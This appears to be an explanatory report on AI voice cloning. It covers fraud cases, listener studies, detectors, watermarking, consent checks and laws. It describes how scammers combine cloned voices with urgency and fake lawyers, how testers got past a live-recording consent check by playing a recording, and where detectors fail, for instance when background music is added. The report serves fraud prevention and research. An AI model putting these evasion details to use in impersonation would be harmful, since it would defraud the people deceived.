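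Politicians are one kind of familiar speaker. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 people on real and fabricated speeches (*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2024). The same fakes were harder to recognise with synthetic voices than with voice actors. Barrington and colleagues add that participants did worse with audio alone than with video, but still better than chance. Listeners could also consider whether the politician was likely to say such a thing, so these results are not only about the voice.

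There is less evidence about the voices of personal acquaintances. Lavan and colleagues mention related work in which people judged clones of familiar voices, including their own. Their ratings of a clone's character depended on how closely it seemed to match the real voice, which suggests that they noticed differences. *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* reports that listeners accepted some copies of a voice as the real person but recognised others as fake.

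### Telephone sound, stress and conversation

Traditional telephone lines carry frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. This limit could hide a vocoder's faults at higher frequencies, but it also removes detail that helps a real voice sound real. When the 2009 Blizzard Challenge passed speech through a simulated telephone line, synthetic speech lost more intelligibility than natural speech did, according to King. That test used much older systems and measured whether people understood the words, not whether they believed the voice was real.

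The experiments also gave listeners unusually good conditions for detecting synthetic speech. Their only task was to judge the voice, and those in Mai and colleagues' study could replay a clip as often as they liked. In the tests of realness, they knew that some of the voices were synthetic, which probably made them more suspicious of real ones. Someone who answers the phone normally expects a human and has to think about what the caller is saying. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool then, and fear or urgency could increase the risk, but none of the three studies tested this.

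Mai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came a little closer to a real call. Its 1,145 participants imagined that they worked in a call centre and decided whether callers were human or AI, but they were judging recordings and could not ask the callers anything.

Barrington and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by asking open-ended questions and keeping a suspicious caller talking. Their results with longer, unscripted clips make this plausible, but the cloned voices in those clips were repeating what a real person had said. In a live call, a person would have to type or speak each answer, or a language model would have to generate it, and the timing would matter as well as the sound. Bailly and colleagues cite a telecommunications guideline that recommends a delay below 400 milliseconds in each direction for natural conversation. They also object to treating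 a recording as equivalent to human speech, because people adjust what they say and how they say it to the listener's reactions.

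## Does better speech synthesis increase voice fraud?

In experiments, listeners often accept a cloned voice as the person it copies. It may seem obvious that better synthesis must therefore lead to more fraud, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Criminals can easily get short recordings of many people.
2. Cloning tools are cheap, fast and usable without the speaker's consent.
3. People who hear a clone often believe it.
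4. A believable voice makes a fraud succeed more often, or lets criminals try it on more people.

There is good evidence that criminals can get the recordings and tools needed to clone voices, but much less that cloned voices make fraud more successful. The conclusion that better speech synthesis increases voice fraud depends on the second claim.

### Finding a recording

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) says that scammers can take a person's voice from social media videos. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a percentage match does not measure how many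 people the clone would fool. But three seconds is plausible, because VALL-E also worked from that much speech.

To imitate somebody's grandchild, however, a caller needs a recording and also has to know who the grandparent is and how to reach them. Some people have no public recordings. Executives and politicians are easier to imitate because they give speeches and interviews, and it is easy to find out who works for them or might vote for them.

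### Cloning without consent

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew (2025). The safeguards and prices below come from NBC Miami.

| Product | What the user had to do | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box to confirm permission | $5 |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box to confirm permission | Free |
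| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | $1 |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Free |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami counts five products with weak safeguards, because the testers got past Resemble AI's requirement by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's consent statement was harder to fake, though a clone from another service could read it.

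Other tests had similar results. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024) describes one in which popular tools imitated political leaders. The news outlet Proof examined eight platforms in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to check consent. The Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) published letters to cloning companies in which Senator Margaret Hassan cites that finding.

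In 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, retested Speechify, one of the six products. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud but did not check whether they read the right words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to repeat the message of a notorious 2024 robocall. Speechify's voices also read out scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail. The cheapest Speechify Studio plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually at $228. The federation filed the complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and attorneys general, so these are the claims of a group that wants the authorities to act.

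These tests show that misuse is easy, but they don't measure how common it is. Companies can also ban users or block particular voices. ElevenLabs, for example, has a list of public figures whose voices users may not clone. But even if companies were stricter, people could still clone voices, because anyone with a suitable computer can run published models such as F5-TTS without a company's permission.

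A more serious objection is that quality is separate from price and access. If criminals could already buy a convincing clone for $5 or less in 2025, further improvements in synthesis may make little difference to them.

### Believing the voice

In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the listeners who accepted clones did not know the speakers and were not on the phone with someone demanding money.

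Real cases are harder to interpret. Arshad describes a call in which a man told Deborah Del Mastro, of California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He then played a voice that cried, apologised and said it was scared. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter had been at work the whole time.

Del Mastro was sure that the voice was her daughter's, but nobody else appears to have identified it. The man did most of the talking, and the other voice was on the line only briefly. Cloning systems are also weaker at emotion than at ordinary speech, so a panicking voice is one of the harder things to produce from a video of someone speaking calmly. The voice could have been a clone or a recording of another crying woman, which a terrified parent might well mistake for her own child.

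TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes a call that did not frighten its target. A man got a call from his "wife" asking for a credit card number while his wife was at home with him. He wrote that the voice sounded exactly like her but had a strange rhythm. He thought the replies came too fast for AI, so he suspected a voice filter. He did not record the call, so no one can check this now.

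People don't always fall for such calls. In 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of calls in which criminals allegedly used AI to sound like relatives or police officers. According to the Joint Economic Committee, the calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000. These reports include failed calls, which a list of cases in which somebody paid would omit. They don't give a success rate, though, because some victims and many people who hang up never report the calls.

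### What a clone adds to an impostor call

Impostors fooled people on the phone long before neural networks could copy a voice. In a "grandparent scam", the caller claims that a relative is in jail or has had an accident and needs money at once. Brookman notes that scammers used to roughly imitate a young relative. The story made an odd-sounding voice plausible, and the urgency left the target little time to think about it.

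To see what cloning would have to change, suppose criminals make n calls, a share p of the targets pay, and the average payment is d. The total loss is

L = n · p · d.

A more convincing voice does not necessarily lead to more fraud, because cloned calls may take longer to prepare. Suppose criminals make 10,000 ordinary impostor calls, 1% succeed, and each success brings in $5,000. The loss is $500,000. If cloning doubles the success rate to 2%, but finding a recording and the right relative takes so long that the criminals can make only 5,000 calls, the loss in this hypothetical case is still $500,000. If criminals make cloned calls instead of ordinary ones, the harm from cloning is only the difference between the harm the cloned calls cause and the harm the ordinary calls would have caused.

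Voice cloning is of no use in many frauds. Few people know the voice of anyone at their bank or tax office, so any competent voice will do. Better synthesis could still help these fraudsters cut labour costs by replacing human callers.

There is some evidence that a familiar voice helps fraudsters. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people are more inclined to believe a voice whose timbre resembles that of someone they know. The best example is from Hong Kong, where a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues. The worker had at first suspected phishing, and the deepfakes seem to have overcome that suspicion, which makes the case more informative than most. But the call included faces as well as voices, so it is impossible to tell how much the voices contributed.

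The case for greater scale relies partly on live conversation. The security company NCC Group reported in 2025 that people with limited skills and money could change their voice into someone else's during a call. This is voice conversion, not text-to-speech, so even where a criminal did use a copied voice, progress in text-to-speech is only part of the explanation. Brookman also cites research in which AI reduced the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. If the cost of spoken messages falls similarly, n could rise a great deal. But that research was about written messages, and cheap text would increase fraud even if synthetic voices had never improved.

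Testing whether better speech synthesis increases voice fraud requires comparing the same type of fraud with and without a cloned voice. Individual cases cannot provide that comparison, however large the sums involved.

### How well five cases establish the use of a clone

| Case | Evidence that someone used a clone | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Press accounts of a call | Weak |
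| New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | A widely heard recording; the organiser's admission | Strong |
| Impersonation of Marco Rubio, 2025 | Official account | Moderate |
| Florida sheriff's office, October 2026 | Statement by the sheriff; a voicemail exists | Moderate |
| Executive impersonation, $129 million, November 2026 | Indictment; no trial yet | Moderate to strong |

The 2019 case does not support the claim that *better* synthesis increases fraud, although people often cite it as evidence. A manager at a British energy company wired about $240,000 to Hungary after a call that seemed to come from his boss. Voice-mimicking software was only "reportedly" used, according to the Washington Post headline that the Joint Economic Committee cites. The call also took place before the MelGAN and HiFi-GAN papers appeared, so if the caller did use a clone, much worse synthesis than today's was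 good enough. If the caller was a good mimic instead, the fraud needed no synthesis.

The New Hampshire case is much better established. Thousands of residents received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising it. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. The acquittal does not cast doubt on the use of cloning, which he had admitted. The case proves that someone used cloning for large-scale deception, but not that the call kept anyone from voting. An impressionist could also have recorded the message once for all the calls.

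In July 2025, the press reported on a State Department cable that described AI-generated voice messages sent to foreign ministers and American politicians by someone posing as Secretary of State Rubio. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites the case as an example of a threat to national security. The department was in a good position to know that the messages were not from Rubio, but it takes technical analysis to determine whether a cloning program or a human mimic produced the voice.

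The same problem arises with the Florida voicemail, which threatened a resident with arrest. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) names the imitated officer as Sheriff Steve Moser of Osceola County. Moser is probably a captain, because the article also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon and the local news report behind it refers to a sheriff's captain. Blackmon said that scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his picture, but gave no technical evidence. Similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania used voices resembling those of local officers, with no explicit mention of AI.

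The largest of the five cases is still before the courts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people accused of defrauding companies around the world. The department uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and extradition requests are pending.

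ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the alleged method. An employee first got an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then allegedly called by phone or video, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes image. The "executive" referred the employee to a lawyer, also impersonated by the group, who gave payment instructions. One defendant had a handwritten script for the lawyer's part.

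The cloned voice was thus one part of an elaborate deception. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) lists six victims, whose losses ranged from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and totaled about $31.9 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies account for the $129 million total. The group allegedly targeted thousands, so perhaps one in a hundred paid, or fewer. This rough estimate suggests that the number of attempts mattered as much as the quality of the voices.

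Courts can also convict people of fraud without determining how they produced the voice. The Joint Economic Committee describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in stealing around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim spoke of "my son's voice full of terror". The conviction establishes the theft, but the claim that AI was used depends on what the victims said they heard.

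### What the loss figures count

According to the Consumer Federation of America, people reported $3.5 billion in losses from impostor scams to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. It also cites almost $798 million in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 from scammers posing as government officials, up from $394 million in 2023.

Both categories depend on whom the criminal pretended to be, and they include emails, text messages and calls by humans, so we can't use either total to work out how much money people lost to cloned voices. Reported losses also leave out money lost by victims who tell nobody.

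Winters (2026) testified to the US Senate's committee on aging that scam losses have "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which Winters dates to the end of 2023. The timing is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because the FTC had already reported about $2.7 billion in losses to impostor scams for 2023. If the 2020 figure was about $1.2 billion, roughly two thirds of the increase up to 2025 came before Winters's starting date. AI may account for some of the later increase, but the earlier increase needs another explanation.

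A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. According to Arshad, 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. That figure could be too low if victims didn't notice AI, or too high if they assumed it was used after hearing about it in the news. "AI" also covers far more than voices. We also can't multiply 12% by $68 billion to get the losses from AI, because 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost.

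Companies that sell protection against voice fraud tend to be more confident. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which makes fraud-detection tools, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that the pace of such scams and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". Sood may be right, and such companies see many suspicious calls. But they also benefit when customers are worried, and his statement is weaker evidence than published counts would be.

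Voice cloning lets a criminal imitate a particular person without any talent for mimicry, and at least some criminals have used it. It probably makes certain frauds more effective, especially those in which an employee or relative knows the voice and would otherwise be suspicious. Whether it has increased the total amount of fraud is unknown. There is even less evidence that each further gain in quality will increase fraud, though improvements in emotion and live conversation seem more likely to matter than another tenth of a point in a listening test.

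### The same technique for people who need a voice

Any judgement about voice cloning also has to include its large benefits. Brookman lists audio editing, film dubbing and narration among its legitimate uses. An editor can correct a misread word without bringing the speaker back to the studio, and a dubbed actor can keep their own voice in another language. Brookman also cites headphones that translate several speakers at once and give each translation a copy of the speaker's voice. Speechify began as its founder's way of coping with dyslexia.

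Voice cloning can give people who are losing their speech a synthetic version of their own voice. With older software, they had to record themselves for hours while they could still speak fluently. Anyone whose illness progressed quickly, or who did not think of it in time, had to settle for a stranger's voice. A system that needs only seconds of speech can work from an old video or voicemail.

This also makes the technique useful to a criminal. Descript's requirement that the speaker record a consent statement was the strongest safeguard in the Consumer Reports test, but a person who can no longer speak cannot record one. A service for such people needs another way to confirm who they are and what they have agreed to.

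## Detecting, marking and restricting cloned speech

Someone who gets a suspicious voice message can ask several questions about it, and each needs a different protection.

| Protection | Question | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the audio look synthetic to a program? | Faults left by the synthesis system |
| Watermarking | Did a cooperating tool make it? | A developer who adds a mark |
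| Consent checks | May this user clone this voice? | A company that asks for proof |
| Verification by another route | Is the caller who they claim to be? | A phone number or secret that an impostor doesn't control |

Whether speech is synthetic and whether the caller is genuine are separate questions, and the answers can differ. A woman who has lost her speech might phone her bank using a clone of her own voice, and a detector would be right to flag the call even though she is genuine. The detector would not flag an impostor who is a talented human mimic.

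### What a vocoder leaves behind

A GAN vocoder such as MelGAN expands each spectrogram frame into 256 samples, and the filters that do this can leave a regular pattern in the sound that helps identify it as synthetic. At 22,050 samples per second, a pattern that repeats every four samples is a tone at about 5,500 Hz, which appears as a horizontal line on a spectrogram. The vocoder also has to generate the phases that the mel spectrogram omits, and small inconsistencies between them can also help identify synthetic speech.

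In *WaveFake*, Frank and Schönherr (2021) looked for such traces in the output of six kinds of vocoder, including MelGAN and HiFi-GAN. They made most of their 117,985 clips by turning real recordings into mel spectrograms and back into sound. This kept the words, speaker and timing the same, so any difference from the recording came from the vocoder.

MelGAN and WaveGlow produced a repeating horizontal pattern in their spectrograms. Vocoders trained with a spectrogram loss, such as HiFi-GAN, did not, but their output still differed from the recordings, especially at high frequencies. All the vocoders also slightly lowered the average pitch and made it less varied. People generally could not hear the differences visible in the spectrograms.

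### Equal error rate

A detector gives each clip a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it accepts a clip as real. Raising the threshold stops more synthetic speech but also rejects more real speech:

| Threshold | Synthetic clips accepted | Real clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 14% |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. In this invented example, it is 5%. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

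Frank and Schönherr tested two kinds of detector. The older kind describes each clip by the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands, which keep more high-frequency detail than mel bands do. It learns one statistical model of real speech and one of synthetic speech, and computes

score = log p(clip | real) − log p(clip | synthetic).

The other, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the waveform. These are the equal error rates when each detector learned from the output of only one vocoder:

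| Detector | Trained on | Tested on MelGAN | Tested on HiFi-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | MelGAN | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Statistical | HiFi-GAN | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| RawNet2 | MelGAN | 0.1% | 52.5% |
| RawNet2 | HiFi-GAN | 17.4% | 2.3% |

RawNet2 learned to recognise speech generated by MelGAN almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on speech from HiFi-GAN. It had apparently learned artefacts specific to MelGAN rather than a general difference between real and synthetic speech.

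Training on more vocoders helped RawNet2 detect one it had not seen. When it trained on every vocoder except HiFi-GAN, its error rate on HiFi-GAN fell to 19.6%, which was still about twice as high as that of any version whose training data included HiFi-GAN. Leaving out HiFi-GAN barely affected the statistical detector, which had an error rate of 4.7%.

### ASVspoof 5

WaveFake's main recordings come from a single speaker. ASVspoof, a series of public detection challenges, provides a broader test. Its fifth edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used speech from almost 2,000 people who had recorded themselves on their own equipment. The evaluation set for detectors had 138,688 real clips and 542,086 synthetic ones from 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data. The people who built the attacks could test them against practice detectors and adjust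 them.

| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, supplied by the organisers | 36.04% |
| AASIST, supplied by the organisers | 29.12% |
| Best entry using only the challenge's training data | 8.61% |
| Best entry using outside data | 2.59% |

RawNet2 and AASIST had done well in earlier challenges. Most of the best entries that used outside data started from a large network that had learned general features of speech from many hours of recordings.

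Newer synthesis was not always harder to detect. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors limited to the challenge's own data had the most trouble with MaryTTS, an old system that joins recordings of real speech. An attack that used BigVGAN was among the easiest for them to detect. This makes sense if the detectors relied on vocoder traces, which joined recordings lack except perhaps at the joins. When detectors could use outside data, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect.

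The equal error rate also flatters detectors in one respect, because the organisers find the threshold after seeing the right answers. A bank has to set it beforehand. The challenge therefore also measured

cost = 1.90 · (share of real clips rejected) + (share of synthetic clips accepted)

at a threshold fixed in advance. The weight of 1.90 assumes that 5% of clips are synthetic and that accepting one of these does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real clip: (0.95 · 1) / (0.05 · 10) = 1.90.

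The fixed threshold was −ln 1.90, or about −0.64. The entry with the best equal error rate, 2.59%, scored every clip between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it accepted all the synthetic speech. This is easy to correct if someone notices it before relying on the detector. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) turns 0.1 into −2.2 and 0.9 into 2.2, and the organisers found that this greatly reduced the detection cost.

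### Recordings from real circulation

Detectors do much worse on speech that researchers did not generate themselves. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors trained on an earlier ASVspoof dataset on real-world deepfakes, and their error rates rose by about 200% to 1,000%. Adding the rest of that dataset to the training data did not help RawNet2, whose equal error rate was 33.1%.

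Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on a free checking site called TrueMedia.org. They tested three published detectors as they were, then trained them further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest:

| Detector | As published | After further training |
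|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 55.2% | 17.0% |
| RawNet2 | 48.2% | 20.9% |
| P3 | 43.0% | 15.4% |

These are equal error rates, so the published detectors were close to guessing. The best commercial detector classified 89% of the audio correctly, compared with 86% for the best of the three after further training.

The collection is probably harder than an average sample of online audio, because people tend to submit recordings that they can't judge themselves. The commercial detectors' result may also be too high, because when Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

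Background music was a particular problem for the fine-tuned detectors, lowering their accuracy by about 18% and making them miss more fakes. Music is easy to add to a clip, and Chandra and colleagues say that makers of deepfakes often add it.

### Compression, telephone lines and new generators

A traditional telephone line removes the high frequencies where Frank and Schönherr found the clearest differences. In ASVspoof 5, speech compressed at 8,000 samples per second was harder to classify than speech compressed with ordinary codecs at 16,000.

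The neural codec EnCodec caused even more trouble for detectors. Its decoder resembles a GAN vocoder, so it probably leaves similar traces in everything it processes, including real speech. A detector that looks for those traces would then mistake a compressed recording of a person for a clone.

At least one detector stays accurate on simulated telephone audio. When Frank and Schönherr simulated a phone call, RawNet2's error rate rose sharply, but the statistical detector's never exceeded 0.3%. They tested only three sets of clips this way, and a simulation leaves out much of what happens on a real line.

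*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives two reasons why more training data will not fully solve the problem. First, conditions multiply faster than anyone can collect examples. The 16 attacks and 12 compression settings in ASVspoof 5 already make 192 combinations, and covering them in 42 languages would take 8,064. Second, real and synthetic speech increasingly overlap as synthesis improves and compression obscures the remaining differences, and more examples can't help a detector separate clips that have the same measurable features.

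Detecting cloned speech is difficult partly because test sets lag behind new synthesis systems. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor two older test sets contain speech from the recent systems Dia2, Maya1 or MeloTTS. In August 2026, *AT-ADD* (2026) reported that the best entries in a newer challenge clearly beat the organisers' own detectors but still had trouble with unfamiliar generators and realistic recording conditions.

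### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if cloned calls are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 uses a clone, and that a detector misses 5% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real voices. Out of 100,000 calls:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real voice | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. If p is the share of cloned calls, m the share of clones missed and f the share of real voices flagged, the share of correct alarms is

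p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

With errors of 15% each way, close to the best result after further training on Deepfake-Eval-2024, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

A company could adjust the threshold so that the detector flagged only 0.1% of real voices. If it still caught 95% of clones, about half the alarms would be correct, but in practice this change would make it miss more clones. A better option is to check only calls that are already suspicious. If 1 in 10 urgent requests for a transfer to a new account used a clone, 68% of alarms at the original threshold would be correct. That is enough to justify a second check, but not to accuse the caller of fraud.

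### AudioSeal: training a watermark into sound

A watermark is a faint signal that a synthesis tool adds to its output so that a matching detector can find it later. The detector looks for this signal, so it doesn't need to recognise every synthesis system.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, which trains two networks together. The generator receives speech and produces a quiet signal of the same length, which the program adds to the speech. The detector then estimates, for every sample, the probability p that the watermark is present. Its loss for one sample is

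−log p if the sample has the watermark, and −log(1 − p) if it does not.

For a marked sample, the loss is 0.11 if the detector's estimate is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training leaves some parts of the audio unmarked, so the detector has to learn where the watermark starts and stops. It also alters the marked audio, for example by filtering it or adding noise, which pushes the generator towards signals that survive such changes.

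Other losses keep the watermark quiet. One uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and frequency, so the generator can put more of the watermark where the speech hides it. Training has to balance detection against audibility, because a stronger watermark is easier for both the detector to find and people to hear.

Checking every sample matters when only part of a recording is fake. If someone inserts two synthetic seconds into a one-minute speech, 97% of the samples have no watermark, and a detector that gives one score for the whole file could easily miss the change. AudioSeal can show which two seconds contain the watermark.

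In its creators' tests, AudioSeal detected the watermark almost perfectly after a wide range of audio edits and did far better than detectors that look for synthesis faults. The comparison favours watermarking, because all the synthetic speech came from a tool that added the watermark. The detector needs only one pass over the audio, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that it was up to 100 times faster than earlier detectors, which makes it practical for live audio or a large platform.

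The watermark can also carry a short message that identifies the model. A 16-bit message, for example, can distinguish 65,536 models or versions.

Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular tool made the audio, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the voice is real. Watermarks can be lost or removed, and people who run open models need not apply them.

### Asking for the speaker's consent

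Unlike watermarking, which helps after someone has made a clone, a consent check is meant to prevent unauthorized cloning. The weakest check, which Consumer Reports found at most of the companies it tested, is a box that users tick to say they have permission. This may give the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't verify that the user has permission.

A stronger check is to have the speaker read a sentence aloud. The company can use a speech recogniser to confirm the words and compare speaker embeddings to confirm that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. Microsoft, for example, requires a recorded statement of consent from the voice actor before a customer can create a custom voice. If the sentence is new each time, an old recording won't contain it. The speaker comparison still needs a threshold and, as in detection, a stricter one accepts fewer similar voices but rejects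 some genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone.

Someone could try to pass even a good check with a voice cloned on another service. A company could guard against this by using a detector or requiring a live video call, but that would make more work for honest customers.

### Calling back and agreed code words

Checking a caller's identity through a separate channel works even against a perfect clone, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. The simplest method is to hang up and call the person on a number one already has. An impostor would then need to control that person's phone as well as copy their voice. Caller ID is no substitute, because criminals can fake the number it displays.

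The second route for checking a request has to be independent of the caller. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the fake chief executive referred employees to a fake lawyer, so talking to a second person only reinforced the deception. A company can avoid this by keeping its own list of contacts and requiring another employee to approve any payment to a new account.

Families can agree on a code word in person. It should not be something a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name, and the person who answers the phone should ask for it without giving hints. A relative in real trouble may panic and forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to check further, not proof of fraud. A call to the relative's workplace or to someone who lives with them can often confirm whether the emergency is real.

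All these methods take time, so impostors insist on urgency and secrecy. A company can reduce this pressure with a rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may skip the call-back.

### Laws on synthetic voices

Laws in force or under discussion by December 2026 apply to different people, from the developer of a cloning tool to the person who places a call.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it cannot reach |
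|---|---|---|
| US ruling on robocalls, 2024 | People and companies that place the calls | Voice messages sent through apps |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems and organisations that use them | Criminals who ignore the duty to label |
| China's labelling rules, 2025 | AI services, online platforms and their users | Models that people run privately abroad |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | People who use a voice without permission, and makers of some tools | Offenders whom nobody can identify |
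| NO FAKES Act, a US bill | Nobody unless it becomes law | Private calls, which no platform hosts |

In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire robocall, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they already did for recorded messages. The ruling makes it easier to act against mass calls even when the message is not fraudulent, but it is of little extra help against someone who is already committing fraud, especially from another country.

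Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported the next day that the duties had taken effect. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item, instead gives 2 December 2026. Both dates have now passed, and the later one was probably the end of a grace period for systems already on the market.

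The EU's marking duty also covers open-source systems, which the AI Act exempts from many of its other rules. But the duty applies to the provider, and a criminal who runs a published model on their own computer has no reason to keep the mark.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can notice, such as a spoken notice in an audio clip, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. A service may supply audio without the noticeable label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months.

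In the United States, protection of a person's voice depends largely on state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and covers simulations of it. It also allows lawsuits against people who supply a tool whose main purpose is to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning product with many legitimate uses would probably fall outside this provision.

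The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a similar right, a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, and in July it was waiting for the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*).

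Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, presents it partly as a measure against scammers. It seems better suited to fake songs and advertisements, which stay online long enough for someone to find them and demand their removal, than to fraudulent phone calls, which are over before anyone can complain to a platform.

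The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The risk of censorship is plausible because a platform that faces penalties for leaving a fake online has a reason to remove parody and news reporting too.
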